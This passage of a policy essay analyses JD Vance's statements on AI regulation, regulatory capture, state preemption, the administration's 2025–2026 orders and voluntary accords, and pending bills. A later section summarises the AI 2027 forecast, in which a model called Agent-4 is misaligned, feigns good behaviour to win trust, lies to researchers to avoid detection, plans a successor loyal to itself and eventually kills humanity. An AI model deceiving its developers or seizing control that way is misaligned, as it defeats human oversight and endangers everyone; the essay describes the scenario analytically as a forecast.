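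The agreement among companies to limit their rate of progress deserves more suspicion, because competitors who jointly decide to improve their products more slowly resemble a cartel. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the laboratories' fear that even cooperation on safety could attract competition regulators. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Those terms would suit a company in the lead. Karpf, who studies political communication, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a $30 trillion market.

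Musk and Altman, who were behind, might like a slowdown because it would hold back the leader. We can find a selfish motive for any supporter of the plan, whether ahead or behind, so finding one does little to help us judge the plan. The three companies do share an interest in keeping out newcomers, which is Vance's point. It is also possible that they were frightened. TechRadar's columnist doubted them for a different reason, which was that none of them had said which model the plan would delay.

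People who oppose regulation also have interests. Investors in AI start-ups gain if the government leaves the start-ups alone, and so do companies that sell them chips. Vance, a former venture investor, did not express the same suspicion of these opponents in Kansas or at the Senate hearing.

Karpf distrusts Amodei at least as much as Vance does but comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks a race between a few unregulated companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. Vance's suspicion that companies can't be trusted to write the rules could justify having no rules, but it could also justify having the government write stricter ones without the companies.

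### Rules that spare small developers

The obvious reply to Vance is to exempt small developers. California did this in SB 53, a 2025 law that requires developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei's proposals also cover only frontier companies. Such an exemption would cut the small developer's cost in the invented example from $20 million to nothing, which answers most of the objection about fixed costs.

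Exempting smaller companies does not fully answer the argument. Reed complained at the hearing that a privacy bill's exemption for small businesses would punish them for growing, because they would suddenly have to comply. With the numbers above, a company with $500 million in revenue makes a $50 million profit, and crossing the exemption threshold cuts this to $30 million. It would need $700 million in revenue to earn $50 million again. Some companies would stay just below the threshold or sell themselves to a larger company. Legislators can reduce the problem by phasing in the duties, and a company with $500 million in revenue is not a small start-up.

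Anthropic or OpenAI could easily comply with a law requiring every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, but anyone who releases models openly could not. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and switch the model off, but even a rich company can't do either once it has published the model. Exempting small developers wouldn't help much, because many of them build on open models that larger companies have released. I think this is a better argument than the one about compliance costs, and it fits Vance's support for open source, but he did not make it at the hearing or in Kansas.

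If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a rule against releasing it might be justified even if OpenAI welcomed the rule, because nobody could recall the model after release. Participants in a private Senate forum in September 2023 argued about how bad actors could abuse open models, according to Fortune (2023).

### What the companies have opposed

All the executives at that forum raised their hands when Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked whether the government needed to regulate AI. But big companies haven't supported most of the specific safety rules, as we would expect them to if such rules reliably helped them.

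In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models guard against catastrophic harm. Anthropic asked for changes before giving it cautious support, and the governor vetoed it. *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates*, a reworded copy of a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI's policy staff then lobbied against SB 53, saying they preferred uniform federal rules. Anthropic supported that law. At Vance's 2024 hearing, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, said some large companies were telling policymakers to regulate only what models produce and ignore how companies train them, an approach she thought served only the companies.

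The big AI companies have also written drafts of their own. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on 2 June 2026, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft from Anthropic. It would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Such a high threshold keeps companies from having their models blocked over minor harms, but it also makes the draft a poor way to hold back start-ups, since few of them could build anything so dangerous.

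This record fits a different kind of regulatory capture from the one Vance described. A company might publicly call for regulation in general, fight the stricter state laws, and hope for a mild federal law that overrides them. That would also be a Trojan horse, but the danger would be that the law was too weak, and the remedy would be to strengthen it.

### Vance's condition for a law

When reporters in Kansas asked whether Congress or the administration should lead on regulation, Vance said that ideally both would agree, so that the rules would "stick" and have real consensus behind them. He didn't say what the rules should contain. Such agreement might make a law last longer, but it offers little protection against capture, because companies can lobby both Congress and the White House.

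The condition became harder to meet after the November elections. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected that Democrats could push a bill through the new Congress but thought the White House might receive it coldly. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published his principles for such a bill in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and slower development at the frontier. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative National Review, reported that his proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. If so, it is hard to see them as something the whole industry is secretly trying to get into law.

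## What the administration did about AI, and Vance's part in it

People often call the Trump administration's AI policy "anti-regulation". The phrase covers four different policies, and a government can follow one without the others:

- It can repeal existing rules.
- It can decline to write new rules, leaving companies to existing law and their own promises.
- It can preempt state laws, which means using federal law or federal pressure to override or block them.
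- It can intervene against particular companies or models, case by case, without general rules that tell everyone else what to expect.

Case-by-case intervention is anti-regulation only in a narrow sense, because a company that needs an official's permission to sell its product is under government control even if there are no written rules. The administration has done all four. In 2025 it mostly repealed rules and fought state laws, and in 2026 it relied more on sudden interventions and voluntary agreements. Vance defended much of this in public, but there is little evidence that he shaped it, except in the spring of 2026, when AI models became alarmingly good at hacking.

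### Repeal and a plan for growth

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked the AI order that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. Biden had used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government when they were training a model above a certain size, and to share the results of their safety tests. He hadn't required any model to pass those tests. The repeal therefore deprived the government of information about frontier AI, but the government already had no power to stop a release.

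Three days later Trump signed a replacement. He made American "dominance" in AI the national policy, told officials to undo any agency actions under Biden's order that stood in the way, and asked for an action plan within 180 days. He assigned the plan to his science adviser, his national security adviser and David Sacks, a venture investor advising him on AI and cryptocurrency. The order assigned no tasks to the vice president. Vance's documented role was to present the policy abroad. In Paris, less than three weeks later, he promised a plan that would avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime".

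The plan came out on 23 July 2025, signed by Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio. Most of its recommendations were meant to speed up AI's development and spread, for example through faster permits for data centres and help for companies selling American AI abroad. It also encouraged open models, which Vance had long favoured. The administration declined to write general safety rules, but the plan did address some dangers. It called for research into how models work and how to control them, tighter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and tests of frontier models for national security risks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had been the AI Safety Institute until the administration renamed it, would run the tests.

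Fortune (2025) reported that the hosts of a technology podcast interviewed guests at the launch, including Vance, Kratsios and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The interview shows that Vance supported the plan publicly, but it isn't evidence that he wrote any of it.

Trump also signed an order that month to stop federal agencies from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas", in the words of the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The order partly kept Vance's promise in Paris that American AI would be free of bias. It applied to the government as a customer, not to private users, which made it less intrusive than a law on what chatbots may say.

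### The fight over state laws

While the White House was preparing its plan, Republicans in Congress tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws in Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters argued that a start-up couldn't follow fifty sets of rules, and that one strict state could in effect regulate the whole country. Opponents answered that Congress was removing the states' rules without offering any of its own, and that if it then failed to act, as it usually had on technology, nobody would regulate AI for ten years.

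In the Senate, Ted Cruz tried to save the moratorium by linking it to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a shorter moratorium with him and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Vance had no tie to break, so the vote isn't evidence of his opinion. Later that day he broke a tie to pass the rest of the bill. He has no documented role in writing or removing the moratorium.

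Republican leaders tried and failed again in the autumn to pass preemption through the annual defence bill. Congress passed that bill with provisions on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press. A House subcommittee also advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, and preemption was among the issues that divided the parties there too.

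Trump then acted alone, signing an order on 11 December 2025. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* targeted state AI laws that he considered burdensome. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so he told the Justice Department to set up a team to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list the laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override such state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

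One result, according to the law firm Pillsbury, was that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms. New York and California still passed laws on frontier models. The December order gave Vance no task either, and his part in preparing it is undocumented.

Preemption, or replacing state AI laws with federal law, only partly fits Vance's views. A patchwork of state laws hurts small companies most, so he could support one national standard. But large AI companies have also lobbied for preemption, and the federal government sided with one of them in Colorado. If Vance wants to know who benefits when incumbents ask for regulation, he should ask the same about preemption.

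### Proposals for a federal framework

In March 2026 Trump presented a framework for the national law he wanted. The White House's summary lists child protection, communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce. It doesn't mention weapons or loss of control, though it may leave things out. The free speech item resembles what Vance later asked Congress for at Samford University that December, but there is no evidence that he put it in the framework.

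A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, followed in early June. It would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also set up a voluntary federal programme for testing models and make companies disclose mass layoffs related to AI.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called this the best federal framework for frontier AI safety anyone had proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. His objection reflects the wider dispute over preemption, in which hardly anyone opposes a single national rule in principle. The disagreement is over whether a federal law would be strong enough to justify overriding state laws, since a weak one that removes stronger state laws can leave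 less protection than no federal law at all.

### Models that could hack

Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 changed the administration's attitude more than any argument about safety had. Mythos could find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. Banks and hospitals could use such a model to find and fix their own weaknesses, but criminals could use it to break in before the fixes were installed, which may take months at a small-town hospital.

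Vance's best-documented involvement came about a week before Anthropic released Mythos. He and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, questioned the heads of large technology companies about the security of their models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which cites CNBC. Amodei, Altman, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft took part, as did the heads of two cybersecurity companies. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* adds Musk to the list and places the call after Anthropic's demonstration of the model. The reports may describe the same call slightly differently, or there may have been two calls.

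People familiar with an April call between Vance and executives said that a White House briefing had helped to alarm him. He told the executives that models such as Mythos threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants whose local governments couldn't defend them, and said, "We all need to work together on this." The sources are unnamed, but their accounts are more useful than another speech because they describe what he did in private. They suggest that Vance took at least one danger from frontier AI, its misuse, seriously even without a public audience, though he may have wanted to impress the executives. He responded to that danger by asking companies to cooperate.

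The White House was also repairing its relations with Anthropic. The Pentagon had fallen out with the company earlier in the year over how the armed forces could use its models. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was due to meet Amodei on 17 April to discuss Mythos. The two sides talked that day about working together for the first time since the dispute, according to *White House and Anthropic CEO discuss working together amid rising fear* (Arab News, 2026). Neither report places Vance at the meeting.

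### An order postponed, then signed

In May the administration prepared an order that people might have seen as government screening of commercial models. Vance took questions about it at a White House briefing on 19 May. He wouldn't discuss the details but said the administration wanted to promote innovation while dealing with cyberattacks and threats to data privacy (Fortune, 2026).

Trump put off the signing two days later. He said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China. Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had spoken to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One of its unnamed sources said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that Sacks hated the order too. The reporting doesn't show whether Vance argued for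 the order and lost or was happy to see it go.

Trump signed an order on 2 June, and its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), shows how it was supposed to work:

1. Officials design a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".
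3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together pick those partners, so that operators of critical systems can prepare their defences early.

The order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and officials would share newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. One clause states that the section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing. A company could therefore refuse to take part and still release its model.

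CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took the order as a sign that advocates of faster AI development were still in charge. It noted that Bessent's Treasury led the clearinghouse, while the agencies with most of the government's technical knowledge of hacking had a consulting role. The order gives roles to many officials, including the White House chief of staff, but doesn't mention the vice president.

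The scheme was voluntary, so its usefulness depends on who joins. Large American companies that sell to the government have good reasons to cooperate, but a company that does not want to delay a dangerous model has few. The scheme also tested for hacking, so it might miss a model that could help with a biological weapon or one that resisted its operators' control.

### The restrictions on Anthropic

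Within about two weeks, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls on Anthropic, a kind of restriction the administration's order had declined to place on the industry, and the company took down its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Amazon had earlier raised concerns about Anthropic's safety with Bessent. Export controls require a company to get the government's permission before it supplies certain technology to foreigners. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) judged that Lutnick had effectively created a licensing regime that could later apply to other laboratories.

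Lutnick's action didn't break the June order, because export control is a separate legal power. But it made the promise of no mandatory licensing much less reassuring to a company planning a release. Later in the month the White House asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). By then Lutnick had let Mythos back online for limited use, after what he called "significant progress" in Anthropic's work with the government.

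The interventions divided Trump's supporters in the technology industry. Sacks, who had left his White House job by then, warned that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Investors worried that the interventions would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. Security evaluations had found that Chinese models were already as good at hacking as the best American ones. But Dan Shipper, head of the AI company Every, thought the government's involvement "super important". Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said it was hard to build "when there's a moving target".

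Pincus had found the main weakness of case-by-case control. Officials can act quickly on a danger that no legislator foresaw, which matters when models improve every few months. But a company can't plan for a decision that depends on one secretary's judgement, and outsiders can't tell whether officials acted because a model was dangerous or because they disliked its maker. The Pentagon had already tried to label Anthropic a security risk, which made it easy to suspect dislike. This kind of control also rewards companies with friends in Washington, which is what Vance says he fears about regulation.

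Vance has no documented role in the restrictions. In mid-June, two months after he had called in the chief executives, Axios named the people running AI policy as Lutnick, Bessent, Wiles, the economic adviser Ryan Baasch and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who was quarrelling with Bessent over the response. Axios did not include Vance.

### A secret framework and a divided team

On 4 August several technology companies reviewed a draft of the voluntary scheme in Washington. Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, learned that the White House didn't plan to publish it, and that only companies that might take part would know the details. Some secrecy makes sense, since attackers could learn what to look for from a published hacking test, and developers could train their models to pass it. But the public couldn't judge how strict the rest of the framework was, and small developers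 couldn't tell what larger ones had agreed with the government.

At a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina on 1 and 2 September, American officials urged other governments to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation. Kratsios delivered the message, which Vance had earlier given in Paris. Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) noted that the message largely matched what the biggest AI companies wanted, which was less regulation or a role in writing it.

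Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) described a struggle for influence between the Commerce Department and the White House science office, which Kratsios ran. Commerce had legal powers, including export controls, and ran the centre that tests AI models. A source described the science office as a shop of "thinkers" without such powers. A White House spokesperson called talk of a split "fake news".

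The administration was also debating a new regulator modelled on FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The stockbrokers pay for it, and the government supervises it. Such a body could hire experts faster than a government agency, but AI companies would fund it, which would make it an obvious target for capture. Sacks opposed it and said that a "thicket of laws" already applied to AI. Vance's suspicion of the big companies would give him a reason to oppose it too, but he doesn't appear in the article, and his view of the proposal is undocumented.

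### Trump's "hoax" posts

On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for slower development, Trump wrote in a series of Truth Social posts that the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity was "a HOAX". He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and said that China was the only one happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Basu (2026) recounts in *I am the Hoax Buster* that he grouped AI fears with climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments. That afternoon Trump phoned Huang during an interview and told an audience of technology executives over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

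Sacks, a Trump ally, had already described alarm about AI as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". The previous week, he and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated operation tied to the elections.

Trump dismissed the risks of AI in his posts, but he also boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Read literally, this means Trump would intervene case by case, using his own judgement instead of general rules. Anyone who accepts this approach also has to trust every later president, including the Democrat whose censorship Vance says he fears.

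Vance was in Kansas the same day, making his "Trojan horse" remark. He and Trump both found it odd that companies were asking for regulation, but their explanations conflict. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Vance suspected that the companies expected to gain. Rules that would bankrupt the companies would be a poor way to entrench them. Both men might be right about different rules, but neither said which ones he meant. In the accounts of that exchange, Vance didn't repeat the word "hoax" or contradict Trump.

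Congress was divided too. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The draft combined the blocking power that the companies' critics wanted with the preemption of state laws that the companies wanted. The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had reached no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation.

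### The White House meeting

On 29 September, two weeks after the posts, Trump hosted a lunch at the White House for the people who had provoked them: Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai, Nadella, Huang and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Vance, Bessent and the speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, also attended. Trump promised that he would "never stifle" the technology. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* that he then announced that he and the companies had signed a voluntary accord with internal and external reviews of AI, saying, "They understand that they have to self-police."

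The accord covers independent audits and safeguards to keep AI systems from breaking into other systems, according to *Trump Hosts AI CEOs to Discuss Safety Standards* (hcs_$reboot, 2026), a post on the technology site Slashdot that relays a Reuters report. The audits overlap with the first of Amodei's three steps, letting outsiders check each company's work. Within about two weeks of calling the fears a hoax, Trump put his name to precautions against one of them. But the accord is voluntary, like the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024, so a company under pressure from a competitor could quietly do less than it had agreed to do.

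Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vance that day praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. After the meeting, he dismissed comparisons with the killer machines of the *Terminator* films and explained how he thought the country should handle AI's risks. IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) has the fullest account of these remarks. He wanted developers to take responsibility for their products and stop asking the government to regulate them. He thought competition and existing product liability law could do much to control the risks. "Let's actually try what has worked in the past," he said, suggesting that more rules be added if that failed. He accepted that regulation could make people safer, but only if legislators were careful and deliberate about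 it.

This is the closest Vance has come to saying what should protect people in place of new rules. Under product liability law, a person injured by a defective product can sue its maker. The prospect of paying damages gives the maker a reason to be careful, without officials having to decide in advance what counts as careful. This can work well if a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose to one patient, because the patient can show what happened and the company can afford to pay.

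Liability works much less well for the dangers that worried Vance in April. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a water plant, the plant's owner may never learn which model it was, and the developer will blame the criminal. Courts also still disagree about when software counts as a product. Damages can't deter a company from risking a disaster that costs far more than the company is worth, because it can't lose more than it has, and nobody could collect damages after the worst kind of loss of control over AI.

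Most American product liability law is state law, so a federal law that overrode every state rule touching AI could remove the protection Vance was recommending. The three-year clause in the June draft targets state laws written specifically for AI development and would probably not affect ordinary lawsuits. Vance has reason to care about that distinction, but there is no record of him discussing it.

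The case for relying on competition is stronger for some harms than others. Customers may leave a chatbot that insults them or leaks their data, but they have less reason to leave one that endangers strangers. A company that spends an extra month on testing may also lose customers to one that doesn't. Amodei and Altman had been asking for coordination because they thought competition was pushing them to go too fast.

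*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said Zuckerberg had begun thinking about what became the pledge during a state dinner the week before. If that is right, the head of one of the largest incumbents helped design the commitments that he and his competitors would live under, and Vance's warnings about capture should apply to that too. In Vance's defence, a voluntary pledge doesn't impose costs on a start-up that never signed it, so it can't shut out newcomers the way a licence can, though it can still help incumbents by giving Congress a reason to do nothing.

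### The bills before Congress

The November elections made Congress more likely to act on AI. Democrats have turned their attention to preventing its worst harms (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expected a push for heavy regulation but pointed out that any bill would have to survive Trump's veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need many Republican votes, so Londono hoped for a light law that dealt with the main concerns.

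The newsletter Transformer compared three proposals on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they ask of companies:

- The FRONTIER Act, the latest version of a plan by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. One supporter, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom, praised it in a statement carried by Capitol Releases for creating a competitive market of independent verifiers, which he thought would keep up with the technology better than fixed rules.
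- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Vance has no documented position on any of them. At Samford on 1 December he asked Congress for a law on free speech instead. His earlier statements suggest that he would oppose the MONITOR Act, since requiring advance approval could entrench the large companies he distrusts. Freedman's market of verifiers might appeal to him because he believes in competition, although verifiers who depend on AI companies for business might go easy on them. His position on the liability provision in the SAFE AI Act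 would reveal the most, because he said in September that product liability should come before a new regulatory regime, and this provision would make it easier to hold developers liable for what their models do. Senators could ask him whether he supports that part of the bill on its own.

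## The AI 2027 scenario and the question of a pause

Product liability and competition, which Vance recommended in September 2026, correct mistakes after someone has made them. Sixteen months earlier, he had told an interviewer that he had read AI 2027, a scenario in which nobody gets the chance to correct them. The same interview contains his best-known answer about whether the United States could pause AI development. Commentators often describe him as open to a pause if China agreed to one, which is a reasonable guess about what he meant but not something he said.

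### What happens in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a story about the next few years, much of it month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, worked out the events with three colleagues, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the story to make it more readable. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They meant the story as a forecast and recommended neither of its two endings. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI that could do nearly any mental work a person can, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

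In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI that is especially good at AI research, because it wants to outrun China and its American competitors. By early 2026 its models let it make progress on algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would without them. By January 2027 they can triple its unaided pace, and by August they multiply that pace by 25. Agent-4 arrives in September and is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times the speed of human thought and makes roughly a year's progress every week. The gain would be larger if the copies didn't have to share a limited supply of computers for their experiments.

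Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers tried to give it. OpenBrain wanted an honest model but could check honesty in training only on a fairly narrow range of questions. On other questions, a false answer that looked honest scored as well as a true one. Training therefore produced a system that pursues success at its tasks and faster AI progress, and treats its other instructions as a nuisance. The AI Futures Project compares it to a chief executive who obeys regulations only as far as he must. Agent-4 behaves well rather than trying to escape, so that OpenBrain will trust it to design its successor, which it plans to make loyal to itself.

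In AI 2027, China is about six months behind America in mid-2026 and has roughly 12% of the world's AI computing power. It merges its AI companies' research into a national project and, early in 2027, steals OpenBrain's best model. By August it is two months behind. The White House knows AI is unpopular but believes America will lose catastrophically to China if it stops developing AI.

Then OpenBrain's researchers find that the AI has been lying to them about research that could have exposed it. The news leaks, and the company has to decide whether to carry on or go back to a less capable model. The evidence is frightening but speculative. The executives and defence officials who make the decision would also lose a good deal of power by slowing down. The story splits here, as the AI Futures Project summarises it:

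- **The race ending.** OpenBrain carries on. The government uses its AI throughout the military and the civil service, and the AI cites the race with China as a reason to use it even more widely. It directs a rapid build-up of robots. Once there are enough of them to do without people, it releases a biological weapon that kills everyone.
- **The slowdown ending.** The government combines the leading American projects and brings in outside researchers. They switch to a design that keeps the AI's reasoning in a form people can read, so they can catch misalignment as it appears. They succeed in building a superintelligence that obeys a committee of OpenBrain executives and officials. China's superintelligence is misaligned too, but weaker, and the American side buys its cooperation with a share of resources in deep space.

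The United States and China don't stop together in either ending. In the better one, America slows down without waiting for China and still wins because it has far more computing power. AI 2027 is therefore more hopeful about slowing down alone than Vance turned out to be, but only for a country with a big lead and only if a few months are enough to fix the problem. The good outcome for humanity also depends partly on luck, because the committee happens to use its control mostly for good. That might not reassure a politician who distrusts AI executives as much as Vance does.

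A reader can reject the story at several points. A shortage of computers might hold back automated research more than it does at OpenBrain, giving people years to notice trouble. Training might produce sloppy or confused systems more often than ones with a long-term plan. Or the leak might frighten a government into stopping. The AI Futures Project acknowledged some of this uncertainty, writing that its forecast up to 2026 was much better grounded than the rest and that the changes it put in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

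### How the forecasts have moved

For a while AI progressed more slowly than in the scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they had predicted were changing at about 65% of the expected pace, while most of their descriptive predictions were on schedule. By July they had raised the figure to about 75%.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

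The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the world five months ahead of AI 2027 on that measure. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

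This forecast relies heavily on METR's uncertain estimate of the speed-up in AI research. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. The most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model, which was less than three months old, had put the chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 times by November at less than 4%. AI research may be accelerating much faster than even worried people expected, or METR's estimate may be too high. Simpler methods also produced dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, but some of them depend on what AI developers report about their own productivity, so they aren't fully independent checks.

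Lifland and colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier AI development. Ideally, they wrote, the whole industry would pause and an international agreement would follow. Their model for that agreement is AI 2040, a proposal they released in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. The proposal would slow research, make laboratories more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, describe it as a plan to replace the race with about a decade of slower, more open development.

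### What Vance said in Rome

Vance gave the interview, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), at the American embassy in Rome in May 2025, the day after Pope Leo XIV's inaugural mass. Ross Douthat, a fellow Catholic conservative, interviewed him for the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times*. Most of the conversation was about faith, immigration and trade. Near the end they turned to AI, and Vance talked about jobs and about teenagers who grow attached to chatbots. He then said he worried about a world with no cybersecurity, where nobody's bank account was safe, and about AI disrupting communications from space.

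"So yeah, I'm worried about this stuff," Vance said, adding that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on" but hadn't listened to the episode. He didn't name the paper or its author, but he almost certainly meant AI 2027 and Kokotajlo. A few days earlier, the podcast had released *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), a conversation with Kokotajlo about the forecast. Axios also states as fact that Vance read AI 2027.

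Vance gave no opinion of the scenario. He mentioned it right after hacking and satellites, which suggests that he grouped it with those worries, but the central danger in AI 2027 is an AI that deceives the people who built it. He may have read the paper closely and found that part convincing, or he may have only skimmed it. Douthat moved the conversation on by telling him that anyone who had read the paper had "got the gist".

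Douthat then asked whether the US government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't mean "the ultimate Skynet scenario", a reference to the machine that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. He was starting to say that the arms race might make a pause difficult when Vance answered. In the edited version, quoted in thezvi's *AI #117*, the answer begins, "I don't know. That's a good question." Vance said this was his honest answer and gave the arms race as his reason. If America paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" If China didn't, Americans might find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The recording is a little more halting but has the same meaning.

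Douthat had asked whether the government was capable of a pause. A government might be incapable because it has no legal power to order one, because it would notice the danger too late, or because the companies would ignore it. Vance discussed none of these reasons. He treated the question as whether a pause would be wise, and replied by asking about China. Douthat had brought up the arms race, and Vance had mentioned neither a race nor China in his earlier remarks on AI that day.

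The claim that Vance would pause if China did is therefore an inference. thezvi drew it openly, writing that Vance "seems open to" getting China to follow along, and summed up his position as "I'd do it if it was needed and China did it too", which thezvi called an opening bid. That summary is thezvi's paraphrase, though it appears in quotation marks on thezvi's page and could be mistaken for Vance's words.

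The paraphrase has some merit. Vance said he didn't know, and his reason was what China might do. If he had thought America should keep going whatever China did, he could have said no. Three months earlier in Paris, he had told governments that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. His willingness to leave open a question about AI getting out of control was a noticeable change of tone.

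But people often reject an idea by asking a question with an alarming answer. Someone who asks "If we disarm, what will the Russians do?" is rarely offering to disarm. Vance didn't say that he would ask China to stop, what he would do if it agreed, or what evidence would convince him that it had stopped.

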